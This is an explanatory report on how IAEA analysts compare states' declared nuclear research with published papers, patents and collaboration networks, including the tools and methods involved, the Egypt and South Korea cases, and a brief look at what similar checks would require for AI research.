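# Checking declared research against publications, patents and collaborations in nuclear safeguards and AI verification

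## What states tell the IAEA about their nuclear research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, based in Vienna. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) lists 181 member states as of December 2025 and about 2,500 staff. Governments set up the agency in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It also checks that states which have given up nuclear weapons do not make them in secret. These checks are called safeguards. *Treaty Verification* (2025), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes them as technical measures through which the agency seeks to verify independently that nobody misuses nuclear facilities or diverts nuclear material.

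The legal basis for this reporting is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under its Article III, which the preamble of the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* reproduces, every party other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must accept safeguards. It does so by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty that lets the IAEA verify all its nuclear material. The state reports how much uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds, where it keeps them and what has moved, and inspectors count, weigh, sample and seal the material. A state's formal report to the agency about its activities, sites or materials is called a declaration.

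Accounts of nuclear material reveal little about research, which is where a programme to make weapon material usually begins. Most states therefore now also declare some of their nuclear research, and IAEA analysts compare these declarations with what the states' scientists publish and patent. States accepted this duty largely because of what inspectors found in Iraq.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

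Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive agreement in force. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly verified its declared uranium, much of it reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found that it matched the country's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council mandate discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme during the same years. Its engineers had built electromagnetic isotope separators, machines that sort uranium atoms by mass in a magnetic field, and worked on gas centrifuges. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections never covered.

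The comprehensive agreement already legally covered the uranium that Iraq hid, but the agency lacked information pointing to it. The agency also had no practical way to look at places with no declared material, short of a special inspection, which it almost never used. Much of the work on an enrichment plant, such as spinning an empty centrifuge rotor or testing a magnet, also needs no uranium. Engineers can do this work for months while an inspector who audits nuclear material has nothing to count.

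The agency responded with Programme 93+2, a review that began in 1993 and was meant to take two years. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) starts its history of the talks in 1991, the year of the Iraqi discoveries. According to the IAEA's account of the drafting, its Board of Governors was discussing a second draft by March 1996, and the secretariat gave the Board a formal text that June. The agency published the result in September 1997 as INFCIRC/540, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. A state that signs an agreement based on this model has an Additional Protocol, which widens what the state reports and where inspectors may go.

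No state has to sign an additional protocol. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union calls the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together the "current verification standard" and urges the remaining states to join. A state with a comprehensive agreement that joins the protocol must accept every measure in the model text. The terms are easier for the five nuclear-weapon states, because the foreword lets each of them identify which measures it considers useful in its own case.

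### The two research duties

Article 2.a.(i) of the model text requires a state to give the agency a general description of research related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the industrial steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel, and from spent fuel to waste or separated plutonium) and to specify where that research takes place. This applies to research that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that somebody carries out on its behalf. The research can take place anywhere, so a project that a ministry funds in a foreign laboratory counts.

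The article covers only research that does not involve nuclear material, because a state with a comprehensive agreement already has to account for any nuclear material, such as uranium or plutonium, that it uses in research.

Article 2.b.(i) deals with research in which the state has no such part, at a private company, say, or in a university group living on private grants. The obligation here is weaker and narrower. The state has to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information, and the work has to take place on its own territory. Only some subjects count:

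- enrichment, which raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235;
- reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel;
- the processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233.

These subjects are the most closely related to weapon material. The standard is presumably softer because a government may not know everything its companies are working on.

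Neither article covers a private firm's research on designing a new reactor or making fuel if the firm uses its own money and no nuclear material, and the state has not specifically authorised the work. If an analyst finds a paper on such research and no matching entry in the state's declaration, the missing entry does not show that a rule was broken.

Article 18 defines the research that both duties cover. Research counts if it is specifically related to "any process or system development aspect" of converting, enriching or fabricating nuclear material, of reactors or critical facilities (small assemblies for studying chain reactions), of reprocessing, or of the waste processing just described. The definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, health and environmental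 effects, and improved maintenance.

In one invented example, a state institute spins a carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor, with no uranium in it, in a vacuum chamber to test a new bearing. The state must declare this work because it funds the test and the purpose is to develop an enrichment process. In a second invented example, theorists at a public university calculate the energy levels of heavy nuclei and publish the results in a physics journal. The state also funds this work, but need not report it because it is theoretical science.

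Much real research is harder to classify. A group that measures which laser frequencies excite which isotopes of an element can honestly call this atomic physics, but a team designing a laser enrichment plant would want similar measurements. Article 18 contains no test for when basic research becomes process development. The agency issued *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) to help states with the paperwork, but two honest officials would probably still disagree sometimes about how to classify such work.

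Reporting deadlines can also cause innocent mismatches between declarations and publications. Under Article 3, a state makes its first research declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then updates it by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The state therefore need not declare a project that starts on 1 January until sixteen and a half months later, and the researchers may well have published a paper by then. Article 2.a.(x) partly closes this gap by also requiring the state to report its approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research.

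### What inspectors may do with a research declaration

Under Article 4 of the protocol, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state reports, so inspectors cannot simply tour the declared laboratories. The conditions for a visit depend on the kind of place. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site on a selective basis, to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there. They may visit a declared research laboratory away from such a site only to resolve a question about the correctness and completeness of the declaration, or an inconsistency in it. For this they use complementary access, their right to visit places that routine inspections do not cover.

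The IAEA must normally raise a question or inconsistency with the state before it requests access, and it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. If it then seeks access, it usually gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons.

So someone has to raise the question first. A published paper is one of the few things that could prompt a question about a laboratory with no nuclear material, which is a large part of why the agency reviews the literature.

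Laboratories that the state never listed are harder to check. Article 5.c lets the agency choose any location, but only for environmental sampling, such as taking smears of dust from surfaces. Inspectors may look around and measure radiation if the samples do not resolve the question. Research that uses no nuclear material would leave little to find in a smear. The state can also reply that it is unable to give access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

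### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if every statement in it is true. It is complete if it includes everything the state had to report. Checking correctness requires different kinds of evidence from checking completeness.

A declaration's correctness is easier to check than its completeness, because each entry gives inspectors something to verify. Suppose a state lists four laboratories. Given grounds for access, inspectors could visit all four, find every description accurate, and still not know whether a fifth exists. The state can add an assurance that there is no fifth, but that assurance comes from the same source and also needs checking. Evidence about completeness has to come from outside the state's own statements.

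That evidence is lopsided. One paper describing centrifuge tests at an unlisted state institute may be enough to show that an entry is missing. An empty search shows less, and how much less depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the analyst's initial probability that the state left something out, and *d* the chance that the search would have caught the omission. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of an omission is

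*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 50%, the answer is about 5%. With *d* at 90%, it is about 1%. These inputs are illustrative, and *d* is very hard to estimate in practice. But if a state forbids its secret researchers to publish, *d* for a literature search is close to zero, and an empty search leaves the probability close to *p*. This is the main reason to be wary of treating a clean comparison as proof.

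### Three streams of information

The IAEA assesses a state using three streams of information, not only the literature. The first comes from the state itself: its material accounts, facility designs, declarations under the protocol and answers to questions.

Inspectors collect the second stream of information in the field. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

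The third stream is everything else, including scientific papers, patents, conference programmes, trade data, news reports and information that other governments choose to share. It also includes commercial satellite images, and the agency acquired more than 2,800 of these in 2025. The agency collects the public material in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS).

In state evaluation, analysts continually compare these streams of information for a single state. A mismatch between a declaration and other information is a discrepancy, which needs an explanation but does not by itself show a violation. The third stream is valuable here because the state did not compile it for the agency. It is not wholly independent of the state, however, because a government that pays the scientists can often decide what they publish.

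Under Article 15 the agency must protect the confidential information it receives, and states' declarations do not normally become public. Even the agency's yearly results are released selectively. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked the Board to release the safeguards statement for 2025 together with its background and summary. Academics can therefore practise on the open literature but cannot usually check their results against what a state declared.

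### How many states take part

According to the IAEA's statement for 2025, as reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 138 of them also had Additional Protocols. For 75 of the 138, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. People in the field call this the "broader conclusion" because it also covers material the state might have hidden. For the other 63, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, since it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. The EEAS statement gives the same figures of 75 and 63. For 2024, the IAEA reported 137 protocols among states with comprehensive agreements and, again, 75 broader conclusions.

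A state without an additional protocol can get only the narrower conclusion. The agency drew it for 32 such states in 2025. It drew no conclusion for 11 others that still had the original version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. Iran was a separate case because the agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

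Larger totals for the protocol are also correct, but they include states without comprehensive agreements. The IAEA (2025) listed 144 states with protocols in force on 30 June 2025, including six without comprehensive agreements (the five nuclear-weapon states and India). EEAS notes that Guinea and Somalia have since brought both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force. If nothing else has changed, 146 states should now have protocols in force, 140 of them with comprehensive agreements.

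The IAEA can decline to draw a broader conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything. Ukraine went without one again in 2025 because wartime conditions outside its control kept the agency from verifying some declared material, but the agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

No treaty requires a state to declare AI research, whether its own or that of companies on its territory, so an analyst with an AI preprint (a paper made public before peer review) has no declaration to compare it with. Using the nuclear method on AI would first require a duty to declare, and some researchers have proposed agreements that could create one. The negotiators of 1996 could add research to a system under which inspectors had been counting uranium for decades, but the drafters of an AI agreement would have no comparable system to build on. They would also have to decide whether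 to exempt basic research, in a field where a single paper can be both a scientific result and a working method for building a more capable system.

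## How analysts compare a declaration with the published literature

Analysts comparing a declaration with the literature have to collect and sort a lot of papers before they read any of them closely. A state with a large research system produces many thousands of papers a year. Few of them concern the nuclear fuel cycle, and fewer still describe work that the state has to declare.

At the IAEA, the State Factor Analysis section of the Department of Safeguards collects most of the open-source information, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain, and stores it in a database called OSIS. *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018) traces the database back to the mid-1990s. In its early years, staff searched the web by hand, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to upload the files. In early 2018 the agency launched a rebuilt version that automates much of this work.

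### From web search to state evaluation

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the current routine. Software searches the web for keywords related to the fuel cycle and its materials and technologies. It collects journal articles, news reports, government documents, company announcements and social media posts, and can also store photographs, video and audio. New items arrive twice a day. The software tags each one with the country, facility, author or publisher, and stage of the fuel cycle, where applicable, and a machine-learning model predicts how relevant the item is to safeguards.

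Analysts then confirm or discard every item and correct any wrong tags. Each analyst covers a portfolio of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this. The items they keep go into each country's evaluation, which happens roughly once a year. Skoeld and colleagues considered it essential to keep analysts involved in deciding whether an item is relevant, how to classify it and who should receive it.

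Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009) reported in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* that filters processed thousands of items and analysts reviewed hundreds of them daily, while the department carried out more than 100 state evaluations a year. They also noted that the agency can evaluate some parts of an Additional Protocol declaration only if relevant public information exists. These parts include research without nuclear material, equipment manufacture and plans for future nuclear facilities.

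A web feed of this kind works well for catching the announcement of a new reactor, but analysts need bibliographic databases to establish what one laboratory has published over ten years.

### Scientific databases and link analysis

The IAEA itself runs one of these databases, the International Nuclear Information System (INIS), founded in 1970. INIS holds nearly 5 million reports, books, articles, conference papers and other items, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA digital library adds information platform* (2025).

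In *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014), El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, all IAEA staff, combined records from INIS with three outside sources. Web of Science is a commercial index of research papers and their citations, and ScienceDirect is the publisher Elsevier's collection of journals and books. The European Patent Office supplied worldwide patent data, which can reveal work before any paper does. The team wanted to learn what technology a state has, forecast what it might develop, map who works with whom, and check the state's declarations against the results for correctness and completeness.

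The team loaded the records into Palantir, a commercial link-analysis platform that maps connections among people, institutes, topics and places from records such as author lists. Regine Schuler, a team member, explained the procedure at a 2015 meeting of the American Nuclear Society, which Tabirian (2015) covered in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*. The team extracts the author, title and affiliation from each publication and discards whatever is not relevant. The software then shows clusters of links, which analysts must interpret themselves to tell which countries take part in an activity, what material they use and which institutes collaborate.

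The map is useful because a single paper may give only one address. Suppose an engineer lists a university physics department on her papers, but most of her co-authors work at a state enrichment institute. Each paper might look ordinary on its own, and the analyst would notice the connection only by comparing them.

The 2014 work was a set of case studies, done when the department had only recently begun testing such tools. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of projects for which the department sought outside support, shows that the department's systems were still not fully connected eight years later. Staff stored scientific articles in Citavi, a commercial reference manager, and planned to investigate moving those records into link-analysis software.

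### The Physical Model and acquisition paths

A paper on high-strength steel tubes means little until somebody connects it with a nuclear process. Analysts make such connections with the Physical Model, a collection of IAEA documents that goes through the technical routes to weapon-usable material. For each process it describes the technologies and materials involved and lists indicators, which are signs that the process is present in a state. Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, define three grades of indicator:

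- a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, so its presence establishes that the activity exists;
- a medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, so the activity requires it but other activities may produce it too;
- a weak indicator is neither, and may or may not have anything to do with the activity.

By these definitions, a journal article on centrifuges is normally a weak indicator of an enrichment plant, because engineers can build a plant without publishing anything and academics can write about centrifuges in a country that has no plant. But the same article may be fairly good evidence of research. If it reports rotor tests at a named state institute, somebody very probably tested rotors there. Since the protocol requires states to declare the research itself, analysts can use the literature to check a research declaration more directly than they can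 use it to determine whether a hidden plant exists.

The agency uses the Physical Model in acquisition path analysis, which examines how a state could obtain material for a nuclear explosive. Analysts first gather what they know of the state's past, present and planned fuel cycle. They then identify technically plausible routes, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each route would take. A route is plausible if the state could use it to acquire one "significant quantity" of weapon-usable material (8 kilograms for plutonium) within five years. The results influence which safeguards measures the agency applies in the state and how often.

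Published literature mostly helps analysts understand a state's fuel cycle and judge its technical ability. According to Renda and colleagues, open sources provide most of the information on research that uses no nuclear material when a state has no Additional Protocol, whereas they corroborate the declaration when it has one. A series of papers by one group on solvent extraction, the chemistry that separates plutonium from spent fuel, would suggest that the state has trained people and working equipment. An analyst might then shorten the estimated time the state would need to complete a reprocessing route.

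Material accounts and inspectors' measurements matter far more than anything a state's chemists publish for detecting the diversion of declared plutonium from a declared store. Publications are more useful for detecting secret plants, but Renda and colleagues warn that open sources may be least reliable in this case. Governments can control what scientists publish, and industrial staff who follow well-documented processes have little reason to publish.

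The time estimates are also unreliable. Renda and colleagues cite an academic study of US intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, in which some assessments underestimated progress by about as much as the five-year limit. A capability that analysts place five years away may therefore already exist.

### The comparison step by step

IAEA staff have publicly described their tools more fully than their procedure. The sequence below is reconstructed from the protocol's text and these descriptions, so the agency's practice may differ in order and detail.

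1. **Extract the facts.** For each paper the analyst records the authors, their institutes, the process under study, and where and when the work took place. The publication date is a poor guide to timing, because a paper from 2025 may report experiments from 2022. The analyst also notes who paid and whether the work used nuclear material, since these facts determine which reporting duty applies.
2. **Remove exempt research.** Basic science and the other exclusions in Article 18 drop out here.
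3. **Match the rest to declared entries.** The analyst looks for an entry with the same place, process and period. The protocol asks only for a general description, so one entry may cover a dozen papers. An institute may also have changed its name or have several English translations of it.
4. **Sort the mismatches.** A paper is *late* if the work began after the period that the latest declaration covers. It is *foreign* if the work took place abroad and the state had no part in it. It is *exempt* if closer reading puts it outside both research duties, as with a private firm's self-funded reactor design. Anything left over is *unexplained*.

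In this invented example, a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and its energy ministry funds an Institute for Process Engineering. In June 2026 an analyst has the state's latest update, which arrived in May and covers 2025. The only entry for the institute is the development of carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors in Hall 3, without nuclear material. A database search returns five papers.

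| Paper | What the authors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measured the vibration of a carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor in Hall 3 in 2025 | Matches the entry |
| B | Followed groundwater with a radioactive tracer | Exempt |
| C | Began testing equipment for reprocessing in February 2026, with non-radioactive substitutes | Late |
| D | Pressed imitation fuel pellets at a foreign university, which paid for the work | Foreign |
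| E | Tested a laser enrichment component in another town in 2025, on a ministry grant and without uranium | Unexplained |

The match for paper A shows that the state declared the project, but the analyst still has to compare the entry with the paper. If the state had described the rotors as flywheels for storing electricity, the paper would suggest that the entry was incorrect.

Paper B falls under the exclusion for hydrological uses of radioisotopes, so the analyst can set it aside at the second step, before looking at the declaration.

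The state does not have to include the work in paper C until May 2027. Until then, the analyst can check whether the ten-year plan mentions the work. When the next update arrives, the analyst can look for the new entry and, if it is missing, move the paper to the unexplained group.

Paper D came up because one author works at the institute and gave it as her address. Software that tags papers by authors' addresses could easily assign the experiment to the wrong country. Analysts would need to review the paper again if the ministry had paid for the pellets.

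That leaves paper E, whose introduction gives cheaper uranium enrichment as the purpose, so the work is hard to class as basic science. The analyst would search earlier declarations, check whether another organisation had declared the building, and ask a laser specialist to read the paper. If none of this helped, the agency could ask the state. The answer might be innocent, for example that the ministry filed the project under a contractor's name or that an official mistook it for exempt physics.

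The five papers therefore produce one question, but this result depends heavily on how the authors described their work. If paper E had left out the sentence about enrichment and presented its device as a tool for atomic physics, the analyst might have removed the paper at the second step. Such a mistake is probably harder to correct than a false match, because nobody has a reason to return to a paper after removing it.

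Analysts check whether published research appears in the declaration, but they don't treat a declared project with no papers as a discrepancy, since much engineering work is never published in a journal.

### Governments that search their own literature

Officials who compile a declaration may not know about every university group or small company in their country. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes how they can use open-source research to find work that they may have to declare. Its authors come from three US national laboratories, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, teaches the method to other governments.

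Officials start with a list of organisations that might do relevant work, including universities and hospitals. They choose sources, such as company websites, local news and research journals, and write search queries for them. They decide who will search, how often, and how to judge whether a source is credible. Finally, they agree how to follow up on what they find and how to store it. Kovacic and colleagues suggest, for example, checking general news weekly and searching scientific publications in more detail once a year.

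The officials then check each find with the AP Declaration Helper, a program that NNSA developed with the IAEA. It uses a series of yes-or-no questions to establish whether an activity is likely to be declarable. The officials also record the activities they decide not to declare, so that they can explain the omissions if asked years later.

The United States first developed tools of this kind for its own declaration. It signed its protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, and the Department of Energy and other agencies did much of the preparation in between. But Kovacic and colleagues present the five-part search mainly as training for partner states, and it is less clear how far US officials apply it domestically. The US protocol also lets the government withhold information of national security significance, so the US declaration is unlikely to match the US literature completely.

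If a government searches its own literature well, the IAEA should find fewer innocent omissions, which saves time. But agreement between the declaration and the literature becomes weaker evidence of completeness, because officials partly built the declaration from the same papers. Both searches could miss a project that nobody has published on.

### Machine learning and language models

Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that a keyword search finds only documents that contain the chosen terms, even when an experienced analyst writes the query. A search for "centrifuge" could miss a paper that describes centrifuge rotors only as "thin-walled cylinders at high peripheral speed".

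Parada and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that the IAEA had already built prototypes of two tools to help with this. One predicts how relevant a new document is, and the other assigns documents to parts of the fuel cycle according to the Physical Model. The agency was also interested in measuring how similar documents are, which could help analysts notice new research topics and match common research across collaborating states.

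US laboratories have developed tools for the same kind of work. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes five of them, including NukeLM, a language model pretrained on 1.5 million abstracts from the US Department of Energy. Another tool works out whether papers published under the same name are by the same person, which is important for connecting a researcher with an institute.

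Measurements of accuracy are harder to find. *Extracting the Signal from the Noise* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues, 2023) outlines the use of language processing on safeguards information. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024), a summary of later work, states that machine learning has improved collection and review but gives no error rate.

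Slides from a different part of the IAEA give an accuracy score above 99.9% for a model that indexes documents for INIS, a general nuclear library. Assigning subject categories to those documents is a different task from finding undeclared research. It is also unclear how the score was calculated, and the categories vary widely in size. "Materials Science" appears 632,000 times and "Tidal and Wave power" 408 times. If those counts cover all 4.85 million items in the collection, a model that never used the tidal category would still be right about that category for 99.99% of documents. Undeclared fuel-cycle research is presumably rare too, so a high overall score would be weak evidence of how much of it a model finds.

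A more useful measure would be the share of relevant papers that the model ranks too low for anyone to read. When analysts discard items, they learn how often the model flags something useless. To learn what it misses, they would also have to read a random sample of the items it ranked low.

The IAEA has been cautious about larger language models. In January 2025 it invited 30 outside experts to a workshop, which it summarised in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). According to the summary, AI already helps staff find and prioritise open-source information, but it cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Participants suggested that the department consider smaller, more transparent models for retrieving and classifying text. They treated hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) as a persistent property of language models.

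One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant passages in a chosen library, such as the agency's own collection of papers, and gives them to the model along with the question. As Parada and colleagues explain, staff can update the library without retraining the model and can see which passages it used. This would suit the extraction step well, because an analyst can check a date or an address against the paper. Wrongly matching a paper to a declared entry would be more dangerous than wrongly reporting a mismatch, because somebody would investigate a mismatch before questioning a government, but might not check a match at all.

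By January 2026 the department had made AI one of six strategic initiatives, under the name "SGAi". The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists abilities for which the agency wants outside help, including better "consistency analysis in large volumes of safeguards-relevant data". This is close to comparing declarations with the literature, but the department left it out of its 17 top priorities, which do cover advanced analytical tools in general, including machine learning.

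### Time, languages and paywalls

Staff time limits the method at every step. The five minutes to an hour that Krawec reports covers only the upkeep of OSIS, and reading technical papers closely takes more time. The department's 2026 priorities describe a growing workload and strained budgets. Software can shorten the list of papers, but a specialist may still need to judge the borderline ones.

Language limits what a search finds. An English query may miss a report in Korean or Farsi, or find only an English abstract that leaves out where the work took place. Barletta and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the department had enough staff to translate only a limited number of articles in-house. It relied partly on regional collection centres that member states had helped to set up. The 2022–2023 programme still included British-supported centres for East Asia and the Middle East. Processing multilingual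 information efficiently was still among the needs listed in 2026, including on a secure network with no internet connection, where analysts cannot paste a passage into an online translator.

Many of the most useful papers are also behind paywalls. Barletta and colleagues noted that common search engines reach only a small fraction of the available information. The agency therefore pays for subscriptions to scientific databases. In its 2022–2023 programme, the department asked donors for access to more databases and called this support essential. In the same document, it put the unfunded part of its work at €69.1 million over the two years, though database subscriptions can be only a small share of that.

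## Egypt, South Korea and other cases where publications prompted questions

In the invented example, Paper E, on a laser enrichment test, gave the analyst a question to put to the state. The Additional Protocol sets out what the IAEA may do with such a question. The real cases only partly followed those rules, because Egypt and Brazil had no protocol in force at the time and South Korea's took effect midway through the investigation.

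### From a discrepancy to a visit

The agency begins by asking the state. Under Article 2.c of the IAEA model text, a state must on request amplify or clarify anything it has declared, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. An analyst could use this article when an entry is too vague to match with a paper. It fits paper E less well, because the state declared nothing about the laser test. A question about a missing entry fits better under Article 4.d, which lets the state explain itself before the agency requests access. The agency may request access first only if it considers that a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because staff could remove equipment.

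Article 2.b.(ii) helps the agency follow up suspicions that come from link analysis. For example, staff at a nuclear site might keep publishing with people at a nearby engineering firm. If the agency considers that the firm's premises might be functionally related to the site, it can ask the state who works there and what they do, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer.

If the answers leave a question open, the agency can ask for complementary access. What inspectors may do there depends on whether the state has declared the place. At a declared research laboratory, Article 6.c allows them to look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. While the state maintains that the laboratory in paper E did not need to be declared, inspectors may at first only take samples there. If the state concedes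 the omission and adds the laboratory to its declaration, they can do everything Article 6.c allows. Going by the text alone, a state therefore faces a more limited inspection at first if it disputes an omission than if it admits it.

Neither list of permitted activities includes interviewing the scientists or reading their notebooks, though these would often be the quickest ways to settle a question about research. The Board can approve further measures, but interviews would probably depend on the state's willingness to cooperate.

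The state's officials may accompany the inspectors during a visit, provided this does not delay them. Under Article 7, the state can also ask for managed access, which protects commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. In a laser laboratory, this might mean covering a control screen. But managed access must not prevent the agency from resolving its question.

Article 10 then gives the agency 60 days to tell the state what it did, and 30 days to report any result after establishing it. The protocol sets no deadline for the state to answer the original question. The agency asked South Korea a question in 1999, before the country had a protocol in force, and waited more than four years for an admission.

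### Egypt's published experiments

Egypt joined the NPT in 1981 and gave the IAEA its initial declaration in 1982. More than twenty years later, agency staff examined documents published by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority and found signs of undeclared nuclear activities. The agency raised the matter with Egyptian officials in September 2004 and then inspected the country's nuclear facilities several times. This account comes from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*, which covers the report (GOV/2005/9) that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei issued on 14 February 2005.

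The investigation established that Egypt had failed to report:

- uranium and thorium, including 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, more than 9 kilograms of imported thorium compounds and 3 kilograms of uranium metal;
- 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003 in which scientists irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in the country's two research reactors, and similar experiments in earlier decades;
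- a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from irradiated fuel, which Egypt hired a foreign company to build in the late 1970s and tested in 1987 with domestically produced nuclear material;
- the design of a new facility for extracting radioisotopes from irradiated uranium, about which Egypt should have told the agency in 1997.

*The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) also lists unreported, unirradiated fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Egyptian scientists had dissolved some of this fuel in experiments that Egypt did not report either.

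Some of this work was technically close to making weapon material. Uranium tetrafluoride is one chemical step away from uranium hexafluoride, the compound that most enrichment plants process, though Egypt apparently never took that step. Irradiating uranium in a reactor turns a little of it into plutonium, which chemists can separate only after dissolving the uranium. The Egyptian scientists dissolved their samples but extracted no plutonium. The same procedure can also yield medical radioisotopes, so the experiments alone are not enough to establish their purpose. Egypt never completed the pilot plant and later used it for an unrelated project. The Arms Control Association reported no indication that Egypt had a nuclear weapons programme in 2005, though it had pursued a weapons option in the 1960s without getting far.

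Diplomats told the Associated Press about the case in early January 2005. According to Al Bawaba's *Diplomats* (2005), the Egyptian government spokesman Magdy Rady replied that nothing about the country's nuclear programme was secret. On 25 January Egypt issued a press statement, which the IAEA later circulated to all its members as *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). In it, Egypt attributed the problem to "differing interpretations" of what it had to report. Dawn, reporting on ElBaradei's findings, wrote that Egypt had told the agency it had been unclear about its obligations, particularly for small quantities of nuclear material used in research. ElBaradei nonetheless called the repeated failures "a matter of concern".

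Egypt's explanation is believable for a few grams of uranium in a reactor experiment, but harder to accept for a plutonium separation plant, which a safeguards agreement would cover on any reading. The open publication of the work counts in Egypt's favour, because officials who were hiding a programme from inspectors would hardly have let colleagues publish accounts of it. Goldschmidt, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department, saw no reason in the published information to conclude that Egypt had deliberately concealed anything. He also reports that Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal authority to control all nuclear material in the country, which suggests that officials may not have known everything they were supposed to declare.

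The publications gave the agency its reason to ask in 2004, but the admissions and inspections supplied most of the detail. The agency also had an earlier hint, because inspectors had found traces of nuclear material in samples from Egyptian hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The agency asked about these traces in 2001, and Egypt answered in 2003 that the particles came from contaminated reactor water. The agency was still checking that explanation when ElBaradei reported.

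The literature also helped rather late. ElBaradei said some of the activities had taken place 15 to 40 years earlier, and Egyptian officials could not find the records of the experiments from before 1988. The Arms Control Association gives no publication dates for the documents, so it is unclear how long they had been available before an analyst saw their significance.

The 2005 report was incomplete. After October 2006, Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority searched the whole country and found more unreported nuclear material, including several items of depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008, the agency found particles of low- and high-enriched uranium in samples from Inshas, Egypt's main nuclear centre. Egypt thought the particles might have come in on contaminated radioisotope transport containers. The agency had not identified their source, but it stated in its safeguards report for 2008 that the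 issues from 2005 were "no longer outstanding". Goldschmidt objected that the agency had given no details to support this. He pointed out that similar particles in Iran had come from illicit trade with Pakistan and were connected with undeclared enrichment.

Egypt is the clearest public example of papers prompting a safeguards investigation, but the case did not test research declarations under the Additional Protocol. Egypt had no protocol in force, so it did not have to declare research that used no nuclear material. The agency was in effect comparing the publications with Egypt's accounts of its nuclear material and facilities. If the same scientists had worked only with non-radioactive substitutes, their papers would not have contradicted anything Egypt had told the agency.

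### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In 2004 the agency also investigated South Korea, where different kinds of evidence revealed different experiments. The table is based on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), ElBaradei's 11 November report to the Board.

| Activity | What the scientists did | What brought it to light | When the state acknowledged it |
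|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | Passed 700 g of natural uranium oxide through an ion-exchange process | An IAEA enquiry based on open-source information | 21 October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Dissolved a small fuel assembly that had held 2.5 kg of depleted uranium | Particles in environmental samples | 31 March 2004 |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | Enriched about 200 mg of uranium, using 3.5 kg of uranium metal as feed | The state's first declaration under its protocol | 23 August 2004 |

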